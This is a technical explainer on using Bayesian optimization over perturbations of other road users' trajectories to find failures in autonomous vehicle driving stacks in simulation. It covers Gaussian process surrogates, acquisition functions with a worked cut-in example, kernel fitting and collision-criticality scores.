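# Bayesian optimization over trajectory perturbations for testing autonomous vehicle stacks

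## Testing a driving system through simulation queries

An autonomous vehicle's driving stack is the software that turns sensor readings into a plan for the next few seconds, and the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Before engineers trust a stack on the road, they run it in simulated traffic and look for situations in which it crashes, brakes violently or leaves its lane. Bayesian optimization chooses which situation to simulate next. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick a promising candidate, which helps most when each simulation is slow and failures are rare. Here the candidates are trajectory perturbations, which are bounded changes to the way another road user moves. For example, a car in the next lane might start a few metres closer or brake a little harder.

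Autonomous vehicles now operate on public roads, and Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, argue that this makes testing more critical than ever. Road mileage alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, cite estimates that a car would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety with statistical significance, which would take decades at the fleet sizes then projected. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite more than 11 billion miles to determine with 95% confidence whether a system is 20% safer than the average human driver. That figure is larger because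 telling two small accident rates apart takes far more data than showing that one of them is small. Simulated miles are cheaper, but ordinary traffic, simulated or real, seldom produces the situations in which a good stack fails, so testers construct them deliberately.

### What a tester can see of the stack

Most stacks in industry divide the work among modules. Perception finds vehicles, pedestrians and signs in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). Prediction forecasts where other road users will go, and planning picks a path. Other stacks use a single neural network, trained end to end, for much or all of this. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) tested both types in *AdvSim*. They point out that separately developed modules cannot correct errors that compound from one to the next, which is a good reason to run the complete software instead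 of the planner alone. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, perception misses her, prediction doesn't forecast her movement, and the planner picks a path through the spot where she is about to step out. A test that gives the planner everyone's true position would not reveal this problem.

Testing the complete software rules out most tools that depend on knowing its internals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A driving stack can be a black box even to the company that wrote it. Researchers can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but the proofs do not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters, and in 2021 Zhong and colleagues knew of no method that verified a whole automated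 driving system. Outside testers have less information, since suppliers often keep their modules proprietary and most developers use their own simulators.

Even with access to the code, a tester may not be able to compute gradients, which would show how to change each detail of a situation to make a crash more likely. A full gradient requires every step between the other car's motion and the final result to be differentiable, and game-engine renderers, hard-coded rules and path searches over discrete options are not. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) attributes the prevalence of black-box search in this field to the fact that simulators are often not differentiable. Its method partly avoids the problem by taking gradients only through simple equations of vehicle motion and ignoring the path through the renderer and driving software. The method still provoked collisions in two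 learned driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

A tester without gradients can still run the stack in simulation and observe the result. One run on one candidate situation is a query, which returns only a failure score, a number that expresses how close the vehicle came to failing. A simple score is the negative of the smallest distance to any other car during the run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes such testing as appealing in practice because it requires only that the system can be simulated, and names the number of computationally demanding simulations as the main concern. The query budget is the limit a tester sets on the number of simulations or on computing time.

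### A car cuts in

In the example used throughout, the ego vehicle, which the stack under test drives, travels along a motorway at 25 metres per second. A car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of it and then brakes. That car and every other road user in the scene are actors. The car is also the perturbed actor, because the search controls its motion. A scenario consists of the road layout, the actors and their motions over these few seconds.

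Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a tester can describe a scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in and brakes". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value and so yields a single test. For the cut-in, with numbers made up for illustration, the ranges and one concrete test might look like this:

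| Search variable | Permitted range | One concrete test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the ego vehicle when the lane change starts | 5 to 50 m | 12 m |
| Speed of the cutting car | 15 to 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Time at which the lane change starts | 0 to 3 s | 1 s |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 2.5 s |
| Braking after the lane change | 0 to 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

In the concrete test, the ego vehicle closes on the other car at 3 metres per second. If it does nothing, the gap shrinks from 12 metres to 4.5 metres by the end of the lane change, and then the other car brakes. Whether they collide depends on how early the stack recognises the manoeuvre and how hard it responds. A query tests this in simulation. The simulator moves the other car along its path, generates the sensor data the ego vehicle would receive, and passes it to the stack. A scoring function then reduces the run to one number.

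The answer also depends on how the simulator runs the stack. In open-loop testing, the stack plans once and the simulator plays out the plan. In Wang and colleagues' open-loop tests, each stack received one second of lidar data and returned a five-second trajectory, which the simulator played out alongside the paths of the other actors. In closed-loop testing, which Hanselmann and colleagues used, the stack keeps observing and replanning as the scene develops.

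Open-loop and closed-loop testing can give opposite results for the cut-in. In open-loop testing, the stack has to commit to a plan while the other car is still driving straight in its own lane, so it avoids the collision only if it predicted the lane change or happened to leave room. In closed-loop testing, the stack can detect the car drifting across and brake. An open-loop collision therefore shows that a plan was unsafe, but not whether the vehicle would have crashed. Open-loop testing can also miss failures that develop through the stack's own successive actions, such as braking too late and then swerving into an occupied lane.

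Open-loop testing is attractive because it takes less computation. A stack that replans ten times a second runs fifty times in a five-second closed-loop scenario and once in the open-loop version. The simulator can also do less work. Wang and colleagues held the ego vehicle's path fixed while they generated sensor data, so they could simulate the lidar background once and reuse it in every query. In closed-loop testing, the ego vehicle may end up somewhere different each time, so the simulator has to generate its view again.

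### Why random driving and grids find few failures

The simplest search draws the five values at random, runs the test and repeats. If 1 in 1,000 permitted cut-ins makes the stack fail, the chance that 100 random tests all miss is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3,000 runs. Corso and colleagues warn that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. They add that testers often apply these methods late in development, to mature systems in which failures can be extremely rare.

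Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* that random sampling without a failure does not show that no failure exists. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that failures make up less than about one in a thousand of the tests this sampling procedure would generate. This bound does not apply to a procedure that draws cut-ins differently, or to real traffic.

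A grid search tests every combination of values, so the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wang and colleagues describe a similar method as conventional practice in industry: experts write initial scenarios with one or two actors of interest, and a program then varies the actors' locations and speeds. Ten values for each of the 5 variables in the cut-in give 100,000 tests, which would take 69 days at one minute per simulation. A hundred machines in parallel would cut this to about 17 hours, but adding two more variables with ten values each would bring it back to 69 days.

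The example is also small. Hanselmann and colleagues count two variables per actor per time step in a search that controls the other car's acceleration and steering at every step. One actor and ten steps make 20 variables, and a grid with ten values for each has 10^20 points.

The tester learns little from most points in a grid. A car that cuts in 50 metres ahead at a higher speed than the ego vehicle is harmless whatever the values of the other variables, but the grid still runs every combination. The grid can also miss failures because its ten gap values lie 5 metres apart. A stack might brake at once for any gap under 11 metres, have room to spare above 14, and brake too late in between. Tests at 10 and 15 metres would both pass, and the grid would miss the crash at 12 metres.

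### The search problem

Random sampling and grids share a weakness: the results of earlier tests have no influence on the choice of later ones. If a cut-in at 15 metres leaves the ego vehicle half a metre from the other car, a sensible tester tries something similar next. The following formulation leaves room for that kind of learning:

$$
\tau^{*} = \underset{\tau \,\in\, \{\tau^{(1)},\dots,\tau^{(N)}\}}{\arg\max}\; L(\tau), \qquad \tau^{(k)} \in \mathcal{T} \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,N
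$$

Here τ is the motion of the perturbed actor over time, L(τ) is the failure score of the run in which the actor moves that way, and N is the query budget. The feasible set 𝒯 contains the motions that the tester permits. Each should be one that a real car could drive, and should keep the car on the road and clear of the other actors. Without these bounds, the search would return impossible motions that reliably cause collisions, such as a car teleporting into the ego vehicle's path. The search tries N permitted motions and returns the one with the highest score. It may use all the earlier scores to choose each motion, and search methods differ mainly in how they make that choice. Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untried motion a predicted score and an uncertainty.

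Some papers pose the same problem as minimization instead of maximization. Ghosh and colleagues minimize a quantity that is positive when the system meets its safety requirement and zero or negative when it violates it. In either form, the best motion found is a failure only if its score crosses a threshold, such as the value at which two vehicles touch. If no score crosses the threshold within N queries, a failure may still exist among the untried motions.

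This formulation came to driving from the testing of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery such as engines, aircraft and robots. In 2017 a testing tool for these systems introduced Bayesian optimization as a search method, and its developers compared it with established methods such as simulated annealing on industrial cases. Ghosh and colleagues applied the approach to robot controllers in 2018. They observed that a safety rule built from several conditions can change abruptly where one condition takes over from another, which a Gaussian process handles badly, so they modeled each condition separately. In 2019 Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues used the method in CARLA to search for situations that defeat a lane-following network driven by camera images. In 2021 Wang and colleagues' AdvSim searched over whole trajectories to test lidar-based stacks. By their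 count, it covered more than 4,000 scenarios with up to five perturbed actors, compared with two scenarios and two actors in the 2019 work.

### One failure, many failures, or a failure rate

Testers run such searches for different purposes, and a method that suits one may suit another badly. The most modest aim, called falsification, is to find a single failure. One cut-in that makes the ego vehicle crash proves that the stack has a fault and gives its engineers something to repair. The search can stop at the first crash, so the natural measure of success is the number of queries needed to reach it. Corso and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the tester looks for the most likely failure under some model of how other drivers behave. A crash caused by an ordinary lane change deserves attention before one that requires an extreme maneuver.

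Engineers who want to improve a stack usually need many different failures. Repeated maximization of the formula above tends to return to the same peak. For example, once the search has found a crash at a 12-metre gap, cut-ins at 12.1 and 11.9 metres score almost as high. Whether these count as three failures or one depends on the definition, and Zhong and colleagues found no agreed definition. Some studies in their survey counted every failing run, others counted only runs whose parameters lay a minimum distance apart, and several relied on the researchers' judgement. Two methods credited with 40 failures each may therefore differ greatly in the variety of failures they found.

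Estimating how often the stack fails is a separate problem. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, list it apart from falsification among the techniques in their textbook. It requires something that the other aims can do without: a probability distribution p over the motions of other road users. With a failure defined as a score above a threshold ℓ, the quantity to estimate is

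$$
P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{L(\tau) > \ell\}\right]
$$

which is the share of motions drawn from p that end in failure. The fraction of failures among the queries of a search is no substitute for it. If 30 of 75 queries end in a collision, the search was good at finding collisions, and the 40% says nothing about motorway traffic, since the search steered towards dangerous cut-ins on purpose. The surrogate model may still be useful for the estimate. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit one iteratively both to search for failures and to estimate their probability, with the certification of safety-critical systems in mind. An estimate of this kind is only as good as the distribution p. A tester who assumes that drivers rarely cut in at 12 metres will compute a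 low failure rate for a stack that crashes every time they do.

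## How a Gaussian process picks the next simulation

Bayesian optimization combines the surrogate model with an acquisition function, which is a rule for choosing where to sample next (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*). For the motorway cut-in, the surrogate model predicts the failure score from the five search variables. The two parts work together in a five-step loop.

1. Run the stack on a few initial candidates spread over the permitted ranges.
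2. Fit the model to all the scores so far.
3. Find the candidate with the highest value of the acquisition function.
4. Run the stack on that candidate and compute its failure score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

The initial queries give the model its first data. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, cite a rule of thumb of two to five queries per variable, which would mean 10 to 25 for the cut-in. They place the queries by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each variable's range into as many slices as there are queries and puts one query in each slice. With ten queries, the gap and the speed each take ten different values, one from each tenth of their range. Other teams make this stage larger. Zhu, Bemporad and colleagues (2022),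 in *Learning Critical Scenarios in Feedback Control Systems for Automated Driving*, used about a quarter of their budget for it, and Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used 200 queries out of 1,000.

Step 3 is also a search, but it evaluates a formula instead of running the simulator. The formula takes almost no time to compute, and it has derivatives even when the stack has none. Frazier reports good results with an optimizer that uses these derivatives to move toward higher values of the formula. Tu and colleagues draw 600 random candidates, keep the best 30 and improve those by gradient steps, which they say takes negligible computation compared with a simulation.

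### Predicting a score from earlier scores

A Gaussian process treats the scores of any set of candidates as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The kernel function k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores of candidates x and x′, which is large for similar candidates and falls towards zero for dissimilar ones. A high score for a cut-in at 12 metres therefore leads the model to predict a high score at 12.5 metres, but barely affects its prediction at 45 metres.

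Suppose the search has run n tests, x₁ to xₙ, with scores collected in the vector y. For a new candidate x, the model's prediction is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$
\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^{2}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)
$$

Here **k**(x) lists the covariances between the new candidate and each past test, and K is the n × n matrix of covariances among the past tests. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores in which tests similar to the candidate weigh most, and K⁻¹ stops two nearly identical tests from counting twice. The variance is k(x, x) before any test and falls by the amount that the past tests account for. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on where those tests lie but not on their scores. These formulas assume an average score of zero, so testers commonly subtract a constant from the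 scores beforehand.

If the same scenario can return different scores on different runs, the tester adds a noise variance to the diagonal of K, as Awasthi and colleagues do. Frazier advises adding a tiny number, such as 10⁻⁶, to the diagonal even without noise, because two tests very close together make K almost impossible to invert accurately. This addition hardly changes the predictions.

*The Kernel Cookbook* notes that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's generalization. A popular choice is the squared exponential:

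$$
k(x,x') = \sigma_f^{2}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-x_i')^{2}}{\ell_i^{2}}\right)
$$

The signal variance σ_f² sets how widely scores vary overall, and d is the number of search variables. Each variable i has its own length scale ℓᵢ. If two candidates differ in only one variable, their scores have a correlation of 0.61 when the difference is one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. If the gap had a short length scale and the duration of the lane change had a long one, the score would change quickly with the gap and slowly with the duration.

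Functions that follow the squared exponential are extremely smooth. TU Delft's *Gaussian Processes*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the kernel is infinitely differentiable, which is not always desirable, and offers the Matérn family as an alternative. A parameter ν sets the smoothness of a Matérn kernel. For ν = 3/2 and a distance r between two candidates, the kernel is

$$
k(r) = \sigma_f^{2}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)
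$$

The Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 describes functions that have a slope everywhere, though the slope can change suddenly. With ν = 5/2 the functions are smoother. With ν = 1/2 the kernel reduces to σ_f² exp(−r/ℓ), which describes continuous but jagged functions. Moss and colleagues chose ν = 1/2 because it can capture more variation between neighbouring values.

### Turning predictions into a choice

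Acquisition functions choose the next simulation by combining the Gaussian process's predicted mean and uncertainty for each candidate. Choosing by the mean alone would keep tests near the best result so far and could miss a worse failure elsewhere, while choosing by uncertainty alone would spread tests evenly and make little use of the scores.

The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

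$$
\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x)
$$

A large multiplier λ favours uncertain candidates, while a small one favours candidates near those already known to score high. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved for many common kernels that the method's regret, its total shortfall against the best possible choices, grows more slowly than the number of queries. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, still describe the known bound for the standard method as suboptimal.

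Expected improvement has no multiplier to set. Frazier derives it by imagining that one query remains and that the tester will then report the best score observed. If the best score so far is y⁺ and the new test returns f(x), the gain is f(x) − y⁺ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging the gain over the predicted distribution gives

$$
\mathrm{EI}(x) = \big(\mu(x)-y^{+}\big)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y^{+}}{\sigma(x)}
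$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The rule is optimal for the last query, but not necessarily for the earlier ones, since an early query can also pay off by informing later choices. Frazier judged in 2018 that attempts to plan several queries ahead were not ready for broad use, because their approximation errors and extra computation often outweighed the benefit.

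Thompson sampling draws one random function from the distribution that the Gaussian process defines and runs the candidate that scores highest under that function. A candidate with a modest mean can still be chosen if its uncertainty is large, because some of the random functions will peak there. Awasthi and colleagues compare this rule with the probability of improvement, which is the chance Φ((μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ)/σ(x)) that a candidate beats the best score by at least a margin ξ. The probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, so with a small margin it tends to pick candidates close to the current best that are almost certain to be slightly better.

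Other rules rank queries by what they would reveal about the whole range of candidates, such as where the highest score is. Frazier finds these rules most useful when runs are noisy or when the tester can mix simulations that need little compute with ones that need more. Testers who want to map failures instead of finding the worst one can also sample at the boundary between passing and failing.

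### A worked example

Suppose the search varies only how hard the other car brakes after it cuts in, from 0 to 6 m/s². Let x be the braking divided by 2, so that x runs from 0 to 3. Two tests have finished. The test without braking (x = 0) scored −0.5 and the test at 4 m/s² (x = 2) scored 0.5, where a higher score means a closer call. The Gaussian process has mean zero, variance 1, no noise, and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1.

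The two tests are two length scales apart, so their correlation is e⁻² = 0.135. Multiplying K⁻¹ by the scores gives weights of −0.578 for the test at 0 and 0.578 for the test at 2. The candidate x = 3 has a covariance of 0.011 with the test at 0 and 0.607 with the test at 2. Its mean is 0.578 × (0.607 − 0.011) = 0.34. The two tests remove 0.373 of its variance, which leaves 0.627, or a standard deviation of 0.79. The same steps for two more candidates give this table, with ξ = 0 for the probability of improvement:

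| Candidate | Braking | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 3 s.d. | Mean + 0.1 s.d. | Expected improvement | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 m/s² | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| x = 2.5 | 5 m/s² | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| x = 3 | 6 m/s² | 0.34 | 0.79 | 2.72 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

With a multiplier of 3, the upper confidence bound picks x = 3, although x = 2.5 has the higher predicted score, because 2.5 is so close to the test at 2 that running it would add little information. With a multiplier of 0.1, it picks x = 2.5. The choice between the two switches at a multiplier of about 0.43. Expected improvement also picks x = 3, while probability of improvement picks x = 2.5. Thompson sampling, restricted to these three candidates, would pick x = 2.5 about 39% of the time, x = 3 about 32% and x = 1 about 29%.

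Suppose the search runs x = 3 and the score is 0.9. After step 5 adds this result, the prediction at x = 2.5 has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the mean plus 3 standard deviations falls to 1.30. At x = 1 the uncertainty has barely changed, and the same sum is 1.45. The search now ranks gentle braking at x = 1 above x = 2.5, even though both high scores came from hard braking. With a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 3, it would stay near the high scores.

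A multiplier of 0.1 can be reasonable when a separate rule searches where uncertainty is high. Moss and colleagues used 0.1 in their rules for refining failure boundaries and sampling predicted failures, and paired them with such a rule. A tester who uses only one rule needs it to both explore uncertain regions and focus on predicted failures.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on the task. Awasthi and colleagues tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower car on a two-lane highway. The search could vary the speeds of both cars and the distance between them. An exhaustive grid of 1,331 simulations contained two separate failure regions, each about 4% of the grid. In one, the ego vehicle left the road, and in the other, the planner found no valid plan. The team then ran ten searches for each combination of rule and score, with at most 150 simulations per search. Probability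 of improvement missed one of the regions in five of the ten searches when the score was sideways displacement, and in two of the ten when it was the planner's own status code. They report no such misses for Thompson sampling.

A plausible cause of the five misses is how the simulator records planner failures. When the planner finds no plan, the car doesn't move, so the recorded displacement is its starting position, 1.75 metres from the centreline. These failures therefore resemble uneventful runs in the surrogate model's data. Once the search using probability of improvement had found a car leaving the road, it kept testing nearby, and the recorded displacements did not direct it elsewhere. Ten searches per setting are too few to make much of two misses against none, but five against none is consistent with this explanation.

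Tu and colleagues found smaller differences between selection rules under a larger budget. They ran 1,000 tests on each of ten scenarios with five variables. The final model correctly marked 49% of the true failure region with probability of improvement, 51% with expected improvement, and 52% with a confidence-bound rule. With that many tests, the first 200 of them aimed at reducing uncertainty, even a greedy rule has information from across the search space.

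### Smoothness, and length scales fitted to a handful of runs

*Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as nearly unbeatable for relatively smooth relationships with little noise. A driving stack's score is often smooth over much of its range, since a slightly smaller gap usually means a slightly closer call. But stacks also make discrete decisions that cause the score to jump, such as when the planner switches from braking to changing lane at some distance, or perception starts to register the other car one moment later. Ghosh and colleagues modeled each condition of a safety rule separately, but this does not help an outside tester with jumps caused by the stack's own behaviour.

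The kernel determines how easily the search can miss such a jump. The stack in the earlier example fails only at gaps between 11 and 14 metres, so tests at 10 and 15 metres both pass. If the length scale for the gap is 10 metres, a squared exponential kernel reduces the standard deviation at 12.5 metres to 4% of its value before any test, and the search has almost no reason to test there. A Matérn kernel reduces it to 18% for ν = 3/2 and to 50% for ν = 1/2. A rougher kernel gives the search more reason to test between the two passes, but it also requires more tests in regions where the score is smooth.

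All these kernels are also stationary, meaning that they depend only on the difference x − x′ and not on where the two points lie (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). For the cut-in, using one means assuming that the score varies as quickly between gaps of 40 and 42 metres as between gaps of 10 and 12. That is rarely true, since a car 40 metres ahead hardly affects the ego vehicle. A single length scale has to cover all gaps, so if it suits the dangerous short ones, the search wastes tests on the harmless long ones.

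Testers seldom know the length scales in advance, so they estimate them from the scores. The usual criterion is the log marginal likelihood, the log probability density that the model assigns to the observed scores under a given choice of kernel parameters θ:

$$
\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}K_\theta^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K_\theta| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi
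$$

Software adjusts θ to maximize the log marginal likelihood. The term with **y** measures how well the model fits the data, and the term with the determinant |K_θ| penalizes flexible models, which spread their probability over many possible sets of scores. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, shows this trade-off on one data set, where a very short length scale lets the curve pass almost exactly through every noisy point but a longer one has a higher marginal likelihood. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, warns that the function can have several peaks, so two fits to the same data can end at different values of θ that explain the data differently.

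Choosing the length scale by maximizing the likelihood can fail badly with few points, as the worked example shows. With the variance fixed at 1 and scores of −0.5 and 0.5, the log marginal likelihood is −2.12 at a length scale of 1 and rises to −2.09 as the length scale shrinks to zero. The best fit therefore treats the two scores as unrelated. Every untried candidate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the acquisition function is flat and the next query is arbitrary. If both tests had scored 0.5, the likelihood would instead grow without limit as the length scale increased. The model would predict 0.5 everywhere with no uncertainty, and expected improvement would be zero for every candidate. In practice, noise terms and limits on the length scale rule out these extremes, but two or three scores still contain very little information about how fast the score changes.

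Less extreme errors in the length scale also affect the search. With a length scale of 3 instead of 1, the same two scores give a prediction at x = 3 of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is a confident warning about hard braking. With a length scale of 0.3, the prediction is 0.00 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the scores provide no information about hard braking.

Real searches have more than two scores, but they also have more parameters to fit. Awasthi and colleagues began with 15 runs for three variables, which the software used to estimate three length scales, a signal variance and a noise variance. The five-variable cut-in would require estimating seven parameters from 10 to 25 runs. Frazier describes two remedies. The tester can specify in advance a probability distribution over plausible length scales, which the fit then combines with the data. Alternatively, the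 software can average its predictions over many plausible length scales instead of using one estimate, which takes more computing but retains the uncertainty about the kernel.

Tu and colleagues use a larger initial batch. They warn that the kernel can overfit to a small one, so they first run 200 tests where the model is most uncertain, then refit the length scales every 50 tests. They also rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, because a speed between 20 and 30 m/s and a road curvature between −0.002 and 0.002 can't share one fixed length scale. Without the refitting, the share of the failing region they identified fell from 59% to 49%, and without the initial phase it fell to 52%. With neither refitting nor rescaling, the model was useless.

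Their comparison of kernels supports the same conclusion. With a separate length scale for each variable, the squared exponential kernel identified 63% of the failing region and the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 identified 59%, a gap well within the variation between repeated trials. The team preferred the Matérn kernel because fewer of its predicted passes were wrong. When all five variables shared one length scale, the Matérn kernel identified 37%. On this evidence, separate length scales matter more than the kernel family. However, the test somewhat favoured smooth models. To make so many trials practical, the team simulated a fine grid once and interpolated linearly between its points, which removes any jump narrower than the grid spacing.

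### Other surrogates

A surrogate model need not be a Gaussian process. The closest relative uses radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on the past tests. Bemporad (2019), in *Global optimization via inverse distance weighting and radial basis functions*, predicts the score as

$$
\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,\phi\big(\epsilon\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)
$$

where φ sets the shape of the bump and ε its width. The weights βᵢ come from requiring the curve to pass through every observed score. If φ is a Gaussian bump of matching width, this is exactly the mean of a noise-free Gaussian process, and the weights for the worked example are again −0.578 and 0.578.

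The methods part over uncertainty. Bemporad's algorithm, GLIS, uses distance to the past tests instead of a probability distribution. Its main exploration term is

$$
z(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{\sum_{i} 1/\lVert x-x_i\rVert^{2}}\right)
$$

which is zero at a tested point and grows with distance from all of them. The algorithm multiplies z by the range of scores observed so far and by a weight δ, and adds the result to the prediction. (Bemporad minimizes, so he subtracts it.) An optional second term reflects how much the observed scores disagree around the candidate. In the worked example the range is 1. With δ = 2, the value Zhu and colleagues use, the candidates x = 1, 2.5 and 3 get 0.59, 0.79 and 1.28, so GLIS also runs x = 3.

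This approach doesn't fit length scales by marginal likelihood, so it avoids the trouble that fitting causes when there are few points. Bemporad rescales each variable to a common range and found that tuning the bump width by cross-validation brought no significant benefit. However, the approach assumes that all variables matter equally over their ranges. The bumps can also extrapolate badly and predict a high value where the true one is low. Because z is a distance, not a standard deviation, a tester can't use it to estimate how likely an untried cut-in is to fail.

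Bemporad compared GLIS with a standard implementation of Bayesian optimization on ten benchmark functions of two to eight variables, with 100 runs on each. The two found similarly good solutions, and GLIS needed about a seventh of the computing time on average. The time saved matters little in driving tests, because on a six-variable function it was 46 seconds, less than a single simulation takes in many setups. Some of the saving may also be due to the software, because a Python version of GLIS took about as long as a Python package for Bayesian optimization.

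Zhu and colleagues applied GLIS to a controller that keeps its lane, changes lane or brakes to avoid other cars. In the first scenario, one, three or five other cars drove at constant speed. The search chose each car's starting position and speed, giving 2, 6 or 10 variables. Each search had 50 runs for one car and 100 for three or five. Over 20 repetitions, GLIS found an average of 4, 30 and 32 collisions, compared with 0, 2 and 4 for Latin hypercube sampling with no model. In the second scenario, the other car changed lane at a time chosen by the search. A second controller steered that car to keep its path realistic without adding variables. One search of 100 runs found 9 collisions, but there was no random baseline for comparison.

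The collision counts overstate the variety of faults. The tests with five cars exposed the same fault as those with three, in which a car beside the ego vehicle blocked it in and it braked too late for a slow car ahead. The searches had also been useful before the reported tests, because some early "collisions" were caused by programming errors in the controller that the team had not noticed. Zhu and colleagues name Bayesian optimization as an alternative to GLIS but did not run it on their controller, so their results show the value of using a surrogate instead of random sampling but don't show whether one surrogate is better than another.

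A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the candidates into boxes and predicts a constant score within each box. It therefore suits scores that change abruptly and choices without a natural order, such as whether the other vehicle is a car, a van or a lorry. Tu and colleagues left such unordered variables out of their Gaussian process and list this among their limitations. The spread of predictions across trees measures uncertainty, but it is a poor measure far from the data. Most trees extend the same outermost boxes there, so they may give similar predictions even where nobody has run a test.

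Neural networks are worth considering when a search has thousands of results, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. An ordinary network gives a prediction without an uncertainty, so testers who need the uncertainty train several networks and compare their predictions, or use a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Awasthi and colleagues mention Bayesian neural networks and random forests as options but used only a Gaussian process. A search with 75 queries, such as one on the cut-in, has too few results to train a network well, and a Gaussian process fits that many in well under a second.

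A Gaussian process fitted directly to pass/fail results, coded as 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. Moss and colleagues first replace each 0 with a small positive number and each 1 with a number just under one. They then convert these numbers to log-odds and fit the Gaussian process to them. Converting the predictions back gives a failure probability between 0 and 1 for every untried candidate.

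## Scoring a simulated drive

Turning pass/fail results into log-odds keeps the predictions valid but adds no information. When failures are as rare as 1 in 1,000, a search with 75 queries will usually return only passes. The surrogate model then predicts a pass everywhere, and the search gains little over random sampling.

Awasthi and colleagues' simulation recorded a status code of 4 when the planner found no plan and 0 when the run succeeded. With this code as the score, the search scattered its tests over all speeds and distances until one landed in the corner where the planner failed. With sideways displacement as the score, the search soon concentrated on large speed differences, where the car overtakes and swings widest. A graded score such as displacement rises as a run gets closer to failure, so runs that pass also guide the search.

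### Distances and times

Corso and colleagues name miss distance, the smallest distance between the vehicles during a run, as a common choice for scoring collision avoidance. It can be calculated for every run, but it ignores speed and direction. A car that cruises 1.5 metres away in the next lane therefore scores as more dangerous than one that cuts in and forces an emergency stop with 2 metres to spare.

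Time to collision adds the speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most widely used measure of how critical a situation is. For one car following another at distance d, it is

$$
\mathrm{TTC}(t) = \frac{d(t)}{v_{\text{ego}}(t)-v_{\text{other}}(t)}
$$

when the ego vehicle is faster, and infinite otherwise. In the cut-in it is 4 seconds when the lane change starts and, if the ego vehicle does nothing, 1.5 seconds when the lane change ends. The formula assumes that both cars hold their speed. Since the other car then brakes at 4 m/s², they would actually touch after 0.93 seconds.

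Time to collision is suited mainly to scenes in which one vehicle follows another. It is infinite in many junction scenes, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021). Even if two predicted paths cross, a model that treats each vehicle as a point rarely predicts that both will reach the crossing point at the same instant. Using the vehicles' full shapes, or several predicted paths per vehicle, partly solves this. The distance of closest encounter, the smallest predicted distance between the vehicles, can also be used because it stays finite when no collision is predicted.

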